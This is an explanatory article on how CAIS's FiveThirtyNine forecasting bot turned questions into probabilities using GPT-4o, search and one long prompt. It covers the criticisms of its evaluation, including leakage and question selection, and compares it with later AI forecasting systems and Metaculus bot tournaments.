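# How the FiveThirtyNine forecasting bot worked

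## What was FiveThirtyNine, and what did its makers release?

FiveThirtyNine was a forecasting bot on a public website. A user typed a question about the future, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and within seconds got a written analysis that ended in a probability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that works on risks from artificial intelligence, put the bot online in September 2024. Its makers were Long Phan, Andrew Zeng, Mantas Mazeika, Adam Khoja and Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS.

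FiveThirtyNine ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and the team trained no new model for it. They added a web search for news and opinion articles and wrote one long prompt with instructions for weighing the results. The general-purpose model in such a system is called the base model, and the prompts, search tools and code around it are called the scaffold.

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced the bot on September 8 as a reply of sorts to Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight, the election-forecasting site the bot is named after. Silver had said on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* that superhuman AI forecasting was "15 or 20" years away. Results from later systems, not from FiveThirtyNine, now make that estimate look too long. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models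 forecast as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at forecasting. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes part of that report and points out that no forecaster on the relevant leaderboard, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown.

Phan and colleagues wrote that senior policymakers struggle to absorb the relevant facts on complicated topics, and that online arguments over uncertain matters turn into name-calling. They thought a cheap, neutral source of probabilities might help with both. They imagined chatbots that could tell an official how likely a given risk was (one of their examples was China stealing the weights of OpenAI's models). They also imagined forecasts attached to social media posts and news stories, so that a reader of an article on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would see the chance that the bill would become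 law. They warned that people may defer too readily to a number from a machine, that a forecast can bring about the thing it predicts, and that a habit of forecasting can lead people to neglect unlikely disasters.

All of this depended on the forecasts being good. The team claimed that the bot was about as accurate as the combined forecast of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They concluded that it was superhuman, because they considered such crowds mostly superhuman.

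### Judgement, crowds and the Brier score

Some forecasts come from statistical models that use long series of data. A question like the one about Taiwan has no such series, so people forecast it by judgement. They read the news, consider how often comparable things have happened, adjust for what is special about the case, and estimate a probability. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives the usual reasons for automating this work: human forecasting is often expensive and slow, works only in some domains, and is affected by human biases.

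Metaculus collects judgements of this kind. Each question on the site has fixed wording and rules for when it "resolves", meaning when the site records what happened. Members post probabilities and can revise them as news comes in, and the site combines them into a single number, the crowd forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), a blog column on forecasting, describes that number as more accurate than any of the hundreds of estimates behind it. This slightly overstates the crowd's advantage, because an individual can outdo the crowd over a run of questions, but the advantage is real and can be seen in the arithmetic of the most common scoring rule.

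That rule is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who set it out in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average of these squares over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.20.

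Suppose one person says 60% and another says 90%, and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. Because the errors are squared, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. It can still score worse than the best individual forecast, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. Matching a good crowd is therefore much harder than matching a typical person in it.

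But Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with coins and dice. Someone who forecasts coin flips at 50% scores 0.25, while someone who gives a 5% chance to one particular face of a twenty-sided die averages about 0.05 without showing any more insight. A score for FiveThirtyNine therefore means little unless it is compared with the crowd's score on the same questions.

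### Knowledge cutoff, retrieval and retrodiction

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, that text contains nothing. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, based on the model documentation. When FiveThirtyNine went online, its base model's knowledge was therefore almost a year out of date. Phan and colleagues noted, for example, that by default the model treated Joe Biden as still running for president, although he had left the race in July 2024.

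The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches for recent documents and adds their text to the model's input. This helps only if the documents contain the relevant information. If people had discussed a matter on the platform X but no article covered it, the bot could not find out about it. Phan and colleagues also conceded that it did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve.

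The cutoff is also useful for testing. The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but many questions take months or years to resolve. Retrodiction, also called backtesting, gives results immediately. The tester takes resolved questions about events after the model's cutoff, hides everything published after a chosen date, and compares the model's probabilities with what happened. CAIS tested FiveThirtyNine this way on 177 Metaculus questions. One asked whether Israel would carry out an attack on Iran before May 1, 2024, and the bot had to answer it from articles dated before a set day.

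The weakness of the method is leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster. This can happen through the training data, if they run past the stated cutoff. Testers can check for that crudely. Hsieh, Fu and Chen asked GPT-4o who had been appointed Governor-General of Australia in 2024, and it replied with a statement about its cutoff date instead of a name. Leakage can also happen through the search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives three reasons not to trust a search engine's date filter: publishers update pages without changing the date, an old article may sit beside new comments, advertisements or sidebars, and the engine sometimes has no reliable record of when a page first appeared. Even a perfect filter would not prevent all leakage, because Google does not use its 2022 ranking system when asked for results from 2022 only. An article that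 turned out to be right may rank higher today than it did then. Critics soon argued that later information had reached FiveThirtyNine through both its training data and its search.

### What the public could see

CAIS let anyone use the bot for free at forecast.safe.ai. Astral Codex Ten considered it the first high-quality AI forecaster that the public could use for free, and praised the team for this because such systems are usually expensive to run. Every answer used GPT-4o, for which OpenAI then charged about half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

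The demo also displayed the prompt, behind a gear icon. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* said the technical report printed a prompt on its last page. The commenter pasted that prompt into the free version of ChatGPT to see whether the answers would differ from the bot's.

The report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, was about four pages long, and CAIS shared it as a file on Google Drive. FutureSearch's rebuttal, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, gives the full citation, which lists Phan, Khoja, Mazeika and Hendrycks as authors, but not Zeng. FutureSearch builds its own AI forecasters and discloses this conflict of interest at the top of the rebuttal.

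The announcement linked to the demo and the report but not to the code, which was public and which outsiders found within days. One LessWrong commenter read the code that handles article dates and found that it checked date tags in each page's source. The report's only sentence on the subject mentioned the search engine's date cutoff but not this check. Danny Halawi, lead author on an earlier forecasting system, ran the CAIS code, with its models, prompts and retrieval, on a new set of 324 questions.

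The terms for reusing that code are less clear. In late January 2025, the Center for AI Safety's GitHub page listed a public repository called "forecasting", last updated on September 11, 2024, three days after the announcement. Seven of the ten repositories on the page were marked with the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse, but "forecasting" had no licence listed. The repository may still have one, though no published source confirms this either way. Published sources also don't establish whether the demo still runs. CAIS committed to keeping it available only "for now", and although the announcement was still online in mid-2026, that doesn't show that the bot still worked.

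The base model, GPT-4o, was closed. It ran on OpenAI's servers, and outsiders could send it text and read its replies but could not examine or copy it. CAIS had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further on forecasting examples), so CAIS had no weights of its own to publish. It could release only the scaffold, and outsiders could inspect most of it.

### What the report left out

The makers disclosed much less about the test than about the bot. The largest gap was in how they chose the 177 questions from everything on Metaculus, which the report barely described. A little more emerged later in comments under a question about the report on the prediction market Manifold, and the criteria seem to have included a minimum of 20 forecasters per question. The choice matters a good deal because almost any competent forecaster will land close to the crowd on easy questions, and the crowd is weaker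 when few people have made forecasts.

The report also misled some readers by not explaining how it sampled forecasts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted it as saying, "For each question, we sample 5 forecasts", and noted that all metrics were averaged across these. The commenter took this to mean five human forecasts, in which case the bot would have beaten only the average Metaculus member and not the crowd. FutureSearch at first made a similar charge but withdrew it on September 12. FiveThirtyNine's makers probably ran the bot five times on each question, but the report should have made this clear.

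The same commenter asked for results broken down by topic and for a comparison of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Another commenter complained that the report had no significance test, which would have shown how easily chance could produce the difference between the bot and the crowd on so few questions. The announcement gave the headline result as "accuracy" without defining the word.

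## How did it turn a question into a probability?

Phan and colleagues explained the design by tracing how the bot handled one question, whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election. The bot put the chance at 52% after calling GPT-4o twice. In the first call, the model turned the question into search queries. Ordinary software then sent those queries to a search engine and collected the text of the news and opinion articles it returned. In the second call, GPT-4o received the question, the articles and a long list of instructions, and wrote one continuous reply that began with a summary of facts and ended with the probability.

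Most of the steps CAIS presented took place inside one reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model is instructed to write facts, then reasons, then a number, the number can reflect those facts and reasons. But no other program checked the facts before the model used them in its reasoning. The model also couldn't go back to the search engine to fill gaps, as models can in systems with agentic search. FutureSearch called the bot's retrieval the most basic kind.

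### Queries and articles

CAIS began by telling the model to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting". Phan and colleagues don't explain this choice, but chatbots answer as general-purpose assistants by default, and people who write prompts often assign them an expert role in the hope of getting more expert reasoning.

There is little evidence that asking a model to act as a superforecaster improves its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and three other models 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations. The superforecaster instruction improved the Brier score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second study with six models, a longer version of the instruction improved the score by 0.002.

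The search queries determined which facts from after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff the model would see. If they missed a later development, the remaining steps could not supply it, because the model had only the articles and its memory to work with. FutureSearch lists failure to find current information first among the things that go wrong in AI forecasting systems. Its example is an attempt to forecast the presidential election without knowing that Biden had dropped out.

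The search engine then returned its articles. (When testing the bot on past events, CAIS also discarded articles that obviously contained later information, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.) Fresh news can improve a forecast or make it worse. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets. Their prompt had similar stages to the bot's. With the news, the share of correct yes-or-no answers from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, rose from 40% to 68% on finance but fell from 64% to 44% on entertainment.

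Those percentages are rough, since each subject had only 25 questions and one question moves the figure by four points. The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 has 88% correct answers and a Brier score of 0.40, but a forecaster who is on the right side of 50% that often cannot score worse than 0.34. The individual cases are more informative. Without news, a model correctly answered that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on a given day in June. After reading about record highs, it switched to yes. On another question, the model changed a correct no to a wrong yes after reading headlines that called a tariff rise "likely", although the question required the tariff to be in force by a deadline. A third question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. The model at first correctly took MATS for an academic programme. The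 search mostly found articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and after reading them the model answered as if the question were about that trade fair.

Articles can also be false. *The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) used a model to write fake news reports on forecasting questions, each required to include a dateline, concrete numbers and quotations from named officials. CAIS described no step in which FiveThirtyNine checked whether a source was reliable, so the bot's main defence was whatever scepticism GPT-4o applied as it read.

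### From facts to reasons

The second call began with a summary of key facts, which the model drew from the articles and from what Phan and colleagues called its "wealth of prior knowledge". Such a summary reduces long, overlapping articles to the facts relevant to the question. It also lists the facts the model is relying on before it settles on an answer, so a user can check them for mistakes. But if a wrong fact gets into the summary, everything afterwards builds on it. The model may also omit the most important fact, such as the current value of the quantity the question asks about.

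Next, the model listed reasons why Trump would win and why he would not. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* reproduced a CAIS graphic showing both lists. Asking for both is meant to keep the model from settling on the first plausible story and then defending it. The model then weighed each reason by its "strength and salience".

CAIS did not define those two words, and salience is an odd basis for weighing reasons. A reason can stand out because hundreds of journalists wrote about it. Three articles about one opinion poll can also look like three reasons, though they contain only one piece of evidence. And asking for arguments on both sides guarantees that the model will produce some for each, even when one side has no good ones. The prompt printed in *The Corroboration Illusion* requires at least three reasons for yes and three for no, however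 lopsided the question.

Many builders of forecasting systems have used this format. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) includes a prompt derived from Danny Halawi's earlier system. Following this prompt, a model lists reasons for no and for yes, rates and combines them, gives an initial probability, checks whether that number is too confident or not confident enough, and gives a final one. CAIS used much the same sequence, with the summary of facts at the start and a correction for slanted news in the middle.

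Schoenegger and colleagues tested the parts of this format and found very little effect. Asking for pros and cons improved the Brier score by 0.009 in their main analysis, while a longer prompt that took the model through reasons for yes and no in several steps worsened it by 0.004. Both differences could be chance. Their models had no articles to read, though, and weighing reasons may help more when a model has conflicting news to sort out.

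### Correcting for the news

The model was instructed to adjust for negativity and sensationalism in the sources as it combined its reasons. Newspapers cover threats, scandals and crises, and they seldom report that something unsurprisingly failed to happen, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out in a discussion of questions written from news reports. Someone who estimated the chance of a war from a week of headlines about it would probably guess too high.

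CAIS didn't describe the size or direction of the adjustment. For a question about a war, the direction is clear enough, because the event is both bad and dramatic and so the probability should come down. The direction is unclear for the Trump question, since a victory for one candidate is a defeat for the other and the coverage of both was negative and sensational.

The model could also adjust in the wrong direction. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* asked whether two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, which is impossible because all the Californian teams play in the Western Conference and each conference sends one team. The bot discussed the strength of the Western Conference at length without noticing that two of its teams couldn't meet in the finals. It then used the instruction to justify raising a probability that should have been zero, writing that the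 news might "overemphasize the challenges and understate the potential for success", and gave 15%.

### Where the 52% came from

After all this the model wrote a tentative probability. Forecasters do have formulas for this step. In the best known, which follows from Bayes' theorem, the forecaster starts with the odds of the event and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

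final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. Suppose a forecaster starts Trump at even odds, or 1. One piece of evidence favours him with a ratio of 1.3, and another counts against him with a ratio of 1/1.2. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 1.3/1.2, or about 1.08, which is a probability of 52%. These ratios are invented to match the bot's answer. With real ratios, a reader could dispute any one of them and recalculate the result. The multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted, so a forecaster using this method would have to allow for the overlap between the three articles about one poll.

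Phan and colleagues describe no formula for turning the ratings into a probability. GPT-4o rated its reasons, but no program calculated the probability from those ratings. The model wrote the number the same way it wrote the sentences before it, by continuing the text. The prompt that Turtel and colleagues printed works the same way, and its last step reads "Output your final prediction (a number between 0 and 1)". The written reasons may have influenced the 52%, but they didn't determine it. Another run could produce the same reasons with the same ratings and end on 48% or 56%.

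Telling the model to use Bayes' theorem might not have helped. Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, and it made the Brier score worse by 0.030. Only two of their 37 prompts had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, this one included, and both made the score worse. The prompts that looked most helpful asked for the base rate, which is how often similar events had happened before. They improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but this was significant only in a simpler secondary analysis. CAIS doesn't mention base rates in its account of the steps. FutureSearch considers base rates and other simple calculations close to essential for consistent accuracy, but says that language models of the time tended to make such figures up.

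In the last step, the model had to sanity-check its tentative probability, adjust it after further reasoning, and give a final answer. The model can use this step to catch a number that doesn't fit its own argument or is too close to 0 or 100%. The safeguard is weak because the same model is rereading the same articles and its own reasoning, so the check can't recover a fact that the search missed. The tentative number may also anchor the final one. In tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, an instruction to self-critique improved the score by 0.004, and a warning against overconfidence did not improve it.

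Phan and colleagues called the result a "calibrated probability". They hoped the prompt would produce one, but the last step could not ensure it, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together. The technical report also had a section on Platt scaling, which uses a formula fitted on past forecasts to adjust the probability after the model has answered.

Trump won the election, so a forecast of 52% for him earns a Brier score of 0.23. That is slightly better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and we can learn almost nothing about the bot's skill from it. Another user, who listed results in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, got 55% for a Trump win. Each query started a new search and a new reply, and nothing in the design kept the answers consistent with one another. Phan and colleagues admitted that the bot's probabilities were "not always completely consistent",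 and added that the same is true of prediction markets.

### When the articles contradict the training data

The Trump question is a good test of the design because Biden was still in the race according to GPT-4o's training data. Phan and colleagues wrote that the model needed to see articles "to appreciate the change in facts".

Retrieved articles add text to the model's input for one reply but don't change its weights, which still hold outdated information about the election. If several articles describe Kamala Harris's campaign against Trump, the model's reply will normally match them. But a search in September 2024 could also return a June article about Biden's polling, or a piece on turnout in Pennsylvania that never names the Democratic candidate. The model may then use the outdated information for part of its argument, and the summary of key facts can mix statements about two different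 elections.

Telling the model to believe the articles every time would be a mistake. In the share-index and tariff cases that Karkar and Chopra describe, the model's first answer was right, but the model abandoned it after reading recent headlines. A good forecaster relies on the news for who is running for office and on longer experience for how often dramatic events happen. CAIS's correction for sensationalism partly addresses the second point, but none of the steps it described instructs the model on how to decide which source to trust on a given point.

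In a related failure, Astral Codex Ten asked the bot for the probability that Biden would still be president in October 2025. The bot discussed his age at length and gave 55%, which its sanity check did not reject. Old training data was probably not the cause, because when the date was changed to October 2029, the bot mentioned that Biden had dropped out in favour of Harris. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the model had mistaken the first question for a more familiar one, whether Biden was too old to stay in office. The two questions may instead have led to different searches, only one of which found the news.

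### What the design lacked

Phan and colleagues listed the lack of fine-tuning among the bot's shortcomings, and thought that fine-tuning might make it "far more accurate". Later work suggests a smaller gain. Turtel and colleagues had two small models write pairs of forecasts on about 9,400 resolved questions, then trained each model to prefer whichever forecast in a pair was closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, one model's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and the other's from 0.212 to 0.197. GPT-4o, the model FiveThirtyNine used, scored 0.196 on the same questions without this training. Fine-tuning therefore brought much smaller models about level with GPT-4o, but the study doesn't show how much GPT-4o itself would have gained.

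The bot also had no way to reject a question. A user who asked about something impossible, or about an office that doesn't exist, would still get a probability, because every reply had to end in one. The NBA question shows what this could lead to. Adding a sentence to the prompt can partly change this behaviour. When Schoenegger and colleagues told their models to abstain if they could not forecast a question, the models declined roughly 160 times out of 400. But the models' accuracy on the rest did not improve, and a model that declines hard questions may still answer nonsensical ones.

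The bot's dependence on published articles would matter less for a question about a presidential election, which thousands of articles cover, than for one about a small company or a local vote. Phan and colleagues added that the bot was not meant for questions about people's personal lives and that they had not tested it on financial markets.

The bot's developers did not think these weaknesses undermined the word "superhuman". They called the bot "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways" and compared it to image classifiers, which researchers describe as superhuman on ImageNet, a standard collection of test pictures, even though specially altered pictures can fool them. The comparison is generous to the bot, because a user could run into its weak spots by asking about last week's news, without deliberately trying to fool it.

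## How did it differ from other forecasting systems, and which differences matter?

Two of FiveThirtyNine's makers, Mazeika and Hendrycks, had worked on automated forecasting before. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which both co-wrote, released Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two similar sites, along with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date. The researchers used this archive for retrodiction. CAIS later tested FiveThirtyNine by the same method, but with a live search engine instead of an archive.

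The Autocast models were small and wrote no reasons for their answers. The researchers trained them on older questions, and a search program picked ten articles for each new one. On true-or-false questions, the articles raised the accuracy of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 60% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The crowd was right 92% of the time, but that figure uses the last forecast before each question closed, when crowds are most accurate.

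### Halawi's pipeline

Seven months before CAIS launched its bot, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a system with many more parts. A language model first wrote search queries using two prompts. With one, it wrote queries about the question itself, which for an election meant searches for polls. With the other, it broke the question into smaller ones, which added searches on campaign finances and the economy. The system sent the queries to NewsCatcher and Google News, which the team had chosen from five news services by comparing how relevant their articles were.

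The wide search also brought in irrelevant articles. GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system dropped those with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarized the rest, keeping the details relevant to the question. CAIS did not describe a relevance filter for FiveThirtyNine. A filter might have removed the trucking articles that misled the model on Karkar and Chopra's MATS question.

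Two models then read the best summaries and made three forecasts each. The first, an unmodified version of GPT-4, answered three prompts. The most successful prompt used the pros-and-cons format that Turtel and colleagues later adapted, and asked the model to rephrase the question and consider base rates. The second was a version of GPT-4 that the team had fine-tuned to reason without such instructions. The system combined the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

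To make the training examples, Halawi and colleagues ran the system on old questions and collected 73,632 written forecasts. They kept those that had scored better than the crowd, but threw out any that differed from the crowd's probability by more than 15 percentage points, because training on lucky extreme guesses could make the model overconfident. That left 13,253, of which they used the latest 6,000. They also averaged each forecast with the crowd's before training on it, so the model learned partly from the crowd they hoped it would match.

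The test used 914 questions that opened after the models' knowledge cutoff, with forecasts at up to five dates for each. The system's Brier score was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. It did relatively well when the crowd was unsure, scoring 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240 when the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. It did worse relative to the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, possibly because the models hedged even when the evidence was decisive.

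The team then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the fine-tuned model, the score worsened to 0.186. Without news as well, it worsened to 0.206, hardly better than the 0.208 that the same unmodified GPT-4 scored when simply asked for a probability. Retrieval improved the score by about 0.020 and fine-tuning by about 0.007. Without news, the carefully chosen prompts and the averaging together improved it by about 0.002, which could easily be chance.

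These results raise doubts about FiveThirtyNine's design. It used articles but no fine-tuning, so it most resembles the version of Halawi's system that scored 0.186, but without the relevance filter and the averaging. CAIS put most of its visible effort into the prompt, and prompting seems to have been one of the least valuable parts of Halawi's system.

### Other designs from 2024

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) focused on combining forecasts. The researchers asked twelve models, only three of which could search the internet, 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament and took the median answer. The result was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people, but a test with 31 questions can detect only a fairly large difference. The models were also biased towards yes. Their average forecast was significantly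 above 50%, although only about half of the events happened, and averaging can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share.

*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* used the same base model as FiveThirtyNine, GPT-4o, but divided the work among several agents. One agent planned the work, while others ran Google searches or Python calculations for it. The planner could read the results and request more searches or calculations. On 201 questions from the prediction market Manifold, the median of three runs scored 0.169, slightly better than the market's 0.172. GPT-4o without tools scored 0.210, so the scaffold made a large difference. But a single run scored 0.180, slightly worse than the 0.177 that Halawi's pipeline achieved with GPT-4o, so the agents beat that pipeline only when their runs were combined.

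The system most similar to FiveThirtyNine was even simpler. It was a template that Metaculus gave entrants in a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, which began in July 2024. The template used GPT-4o with a single prompt and a news summary from Perplexity, an AI search service. In 2025 Metaculus published a version of the prompt that it calls very similar to the earlier one. In this version, the model notes how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then describes one way to reach a no and one way to reach a yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. CAIS's correction for sensational news has a similar effect on questions about wars, but the Metaculus instruction is useful for dull questions too.

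| System | Search | Article selection | Reasoning | Training on forecasts | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | One round of queries | No relevance filter described | One long prompt | None | None in the demo |
| Autocast models, Zou and colleagues | Fixed news archive | Ten best matches | None written | Yes | None |
| Halawi and colleagues | One round, two kinds of query | Ratings and summaries | Three prompts, plus a model trained to reason | One of two models | Trimmed mean of six |
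| Twelve-model crowd, Schoenegger and colleagues | Three models only | Left to those models | One prompt | None | Median |
| *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* | Agentic | Left to the agents | Planner with tools | None | Median of three runs |
| Metaculus template | Perplexity | Perplexity's summary | One short prompt | None | None described |

### How much search adds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of search, using a system the team had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In the simpler type, the model wrote three queries before seeing any results, much as in FiveThirtyNine. In agentic search, it could read one set of results before deciding what to search for next. The team tested both types with two commercial search services on questions from ForecastBench.

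Without search, the Brier score was 0.123. A single round of queries, which is FiveThirtyNine's type of search, improved it to 0.122 with one search service and 0.117 with the other. Agentic search improved it to 0.118 and 0.114 with the same two services. Agentic search scored better with both, but the choice of service mattered slightly more. With the weaker service, FiveThirtyNine's type of search was barely better than no search.

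The effect looks larger on the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, where the score improved from 0.116 without search to 0.085 in the team's best configuration with agentic search. Other parts of that configuration may account for some of the improvement. Market prices also help explain why earlier studies had found no benefit from search. Researchers often put the current price in the prompt, and the price already reflects much of the news. When Alur and colleagues gave the price to a model without search, its score improved from 0.116 to 0.103, but simply copying the price would have scored 0.096. FiveThirtyNine's users entered only a question, so the bot had to rely on its articles for the information a price would have provided.

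Leakage could exaggerate these gains, since only the versions with search could find information from after the forecast date. The team estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. Live forecasting avoids this problem. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, removing search in the team's live test made the Brier score 3.6 times worse.

### Base models and scaffolds

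The Metaculus tournament for the first quarter of 2025, which had 45 bots and 424 questions, gives an unusually direct comparison. The template with GPT-4o came 44th. The same template with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, came first. A hobbyist's entry, twsummerbot, used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with better prompts, tools, and other scaffolding, and came 8th.

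GPT-4o could evidently forecast much better than it did with a simple prompt. Switching to a better model improved the forecasts even more, with far less work. The comparison of models is also easier to interpret, because the two templates used the same prompt and news service. Nobody can tell which of twsummerbot's additions helped, or how much of its rank was luck.

The GPT-4o template came 4th in the first tournament, which was under way when CAIS launched FiveThirtyNine, and 17th in the next. A design this simple could therefore still compete with other bots in September 2024. Metaculus treats the template's fall in rank as evidence that the other bots improved. The comparison is imperfect, because Metaculus changed its news service after the first tournament and later added questions with numerical and multiple-choice answers.

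Experiments with automatically improved prompts gave mixed results. Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding forecasts close to the crowd's. The new prompt did better than the old one on that measure, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old prompt. In spring 2026, however, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came 7th among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran, ahead of some newer models, though the margins of error overlapped. Metaculus concluded that prompting alone cannot bring a weaker model up to the level of the best. It also found that prompts labelled "Bayesian" did badly in both of its experiments, as one had in the tests of prompts on GPT-4o and other models.

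The points in these tournaments come from a logarithmic score. When Metaculus compares two forecasters, the score on each question is

100 × ln(*a* / *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second forecaster gave to what happened. A score of 10 means that the first gave it about 10% more probability. The peer score extends this idea to comparisons with all the other forecasters.

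In autumn 2025 the five best bots beat plain bots without their scaffolds by 5 to 11 peer points per question. New base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the five bots' lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of base-model progress, and Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months. That estimate is probably too high, because the five bots were picked as the best after the results were known. In the same analysis, GPT-5.1 is about 16 points ahead of GPT-4o, so replacing FiveThirtyNine's base model would probably have helped it more than adding one of these scaffolds.

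Scaffolds matter more when everyone has a good model. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* were using a leading model, and the survey found that scaffolding choices now made a much larger difference. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten. Prize-winning bots in the autumn survey called language models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bots and 2 for FiveThirtyNine. They also tended to use more information sources. But these are correlations, and people who pay for more calls may build better bots in other ways too.

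### When averaging helps

Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their system were unstable. One run might miss a crucial article and another might use the wrong base rate, so they had several agents research each question separately. A simple average of the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number did worse, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that looked for disagreements between the agents and ran new searches to settle them worked better. The system then applies Platt scaling to push the result away from 50%, since language models tend to hedge.

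Adding forecasters does not always help. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against Metaculus's team of professional forecasters, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse. That summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The agent study using GPT-4o had also found, on a small scale, that averaging a strong forecaster with weaker ones can hurt. GPT-4o alone scored 0.210, and its average with three weaker models scored 0.218, where lower is better.

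Combining human and machine forecasts can improve accuracy. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Averaging the crowd's forecast with that of Halawi's system, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's Brier score only slightly, from 0.149 to 0.146.

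### How the best systems compare with people

The main evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. This is weaker than a finding that they are equal, since a test can miss a real difference. Cassi's system, which ranked first, writes smaller questions and search queries, filters the results by relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then produces the final forecast. Halawi's pipeline had most of these parts in 2024.

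The comparison has a serious weakness because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

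By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus calculated that 442 of them had done worse than the market prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the prices.

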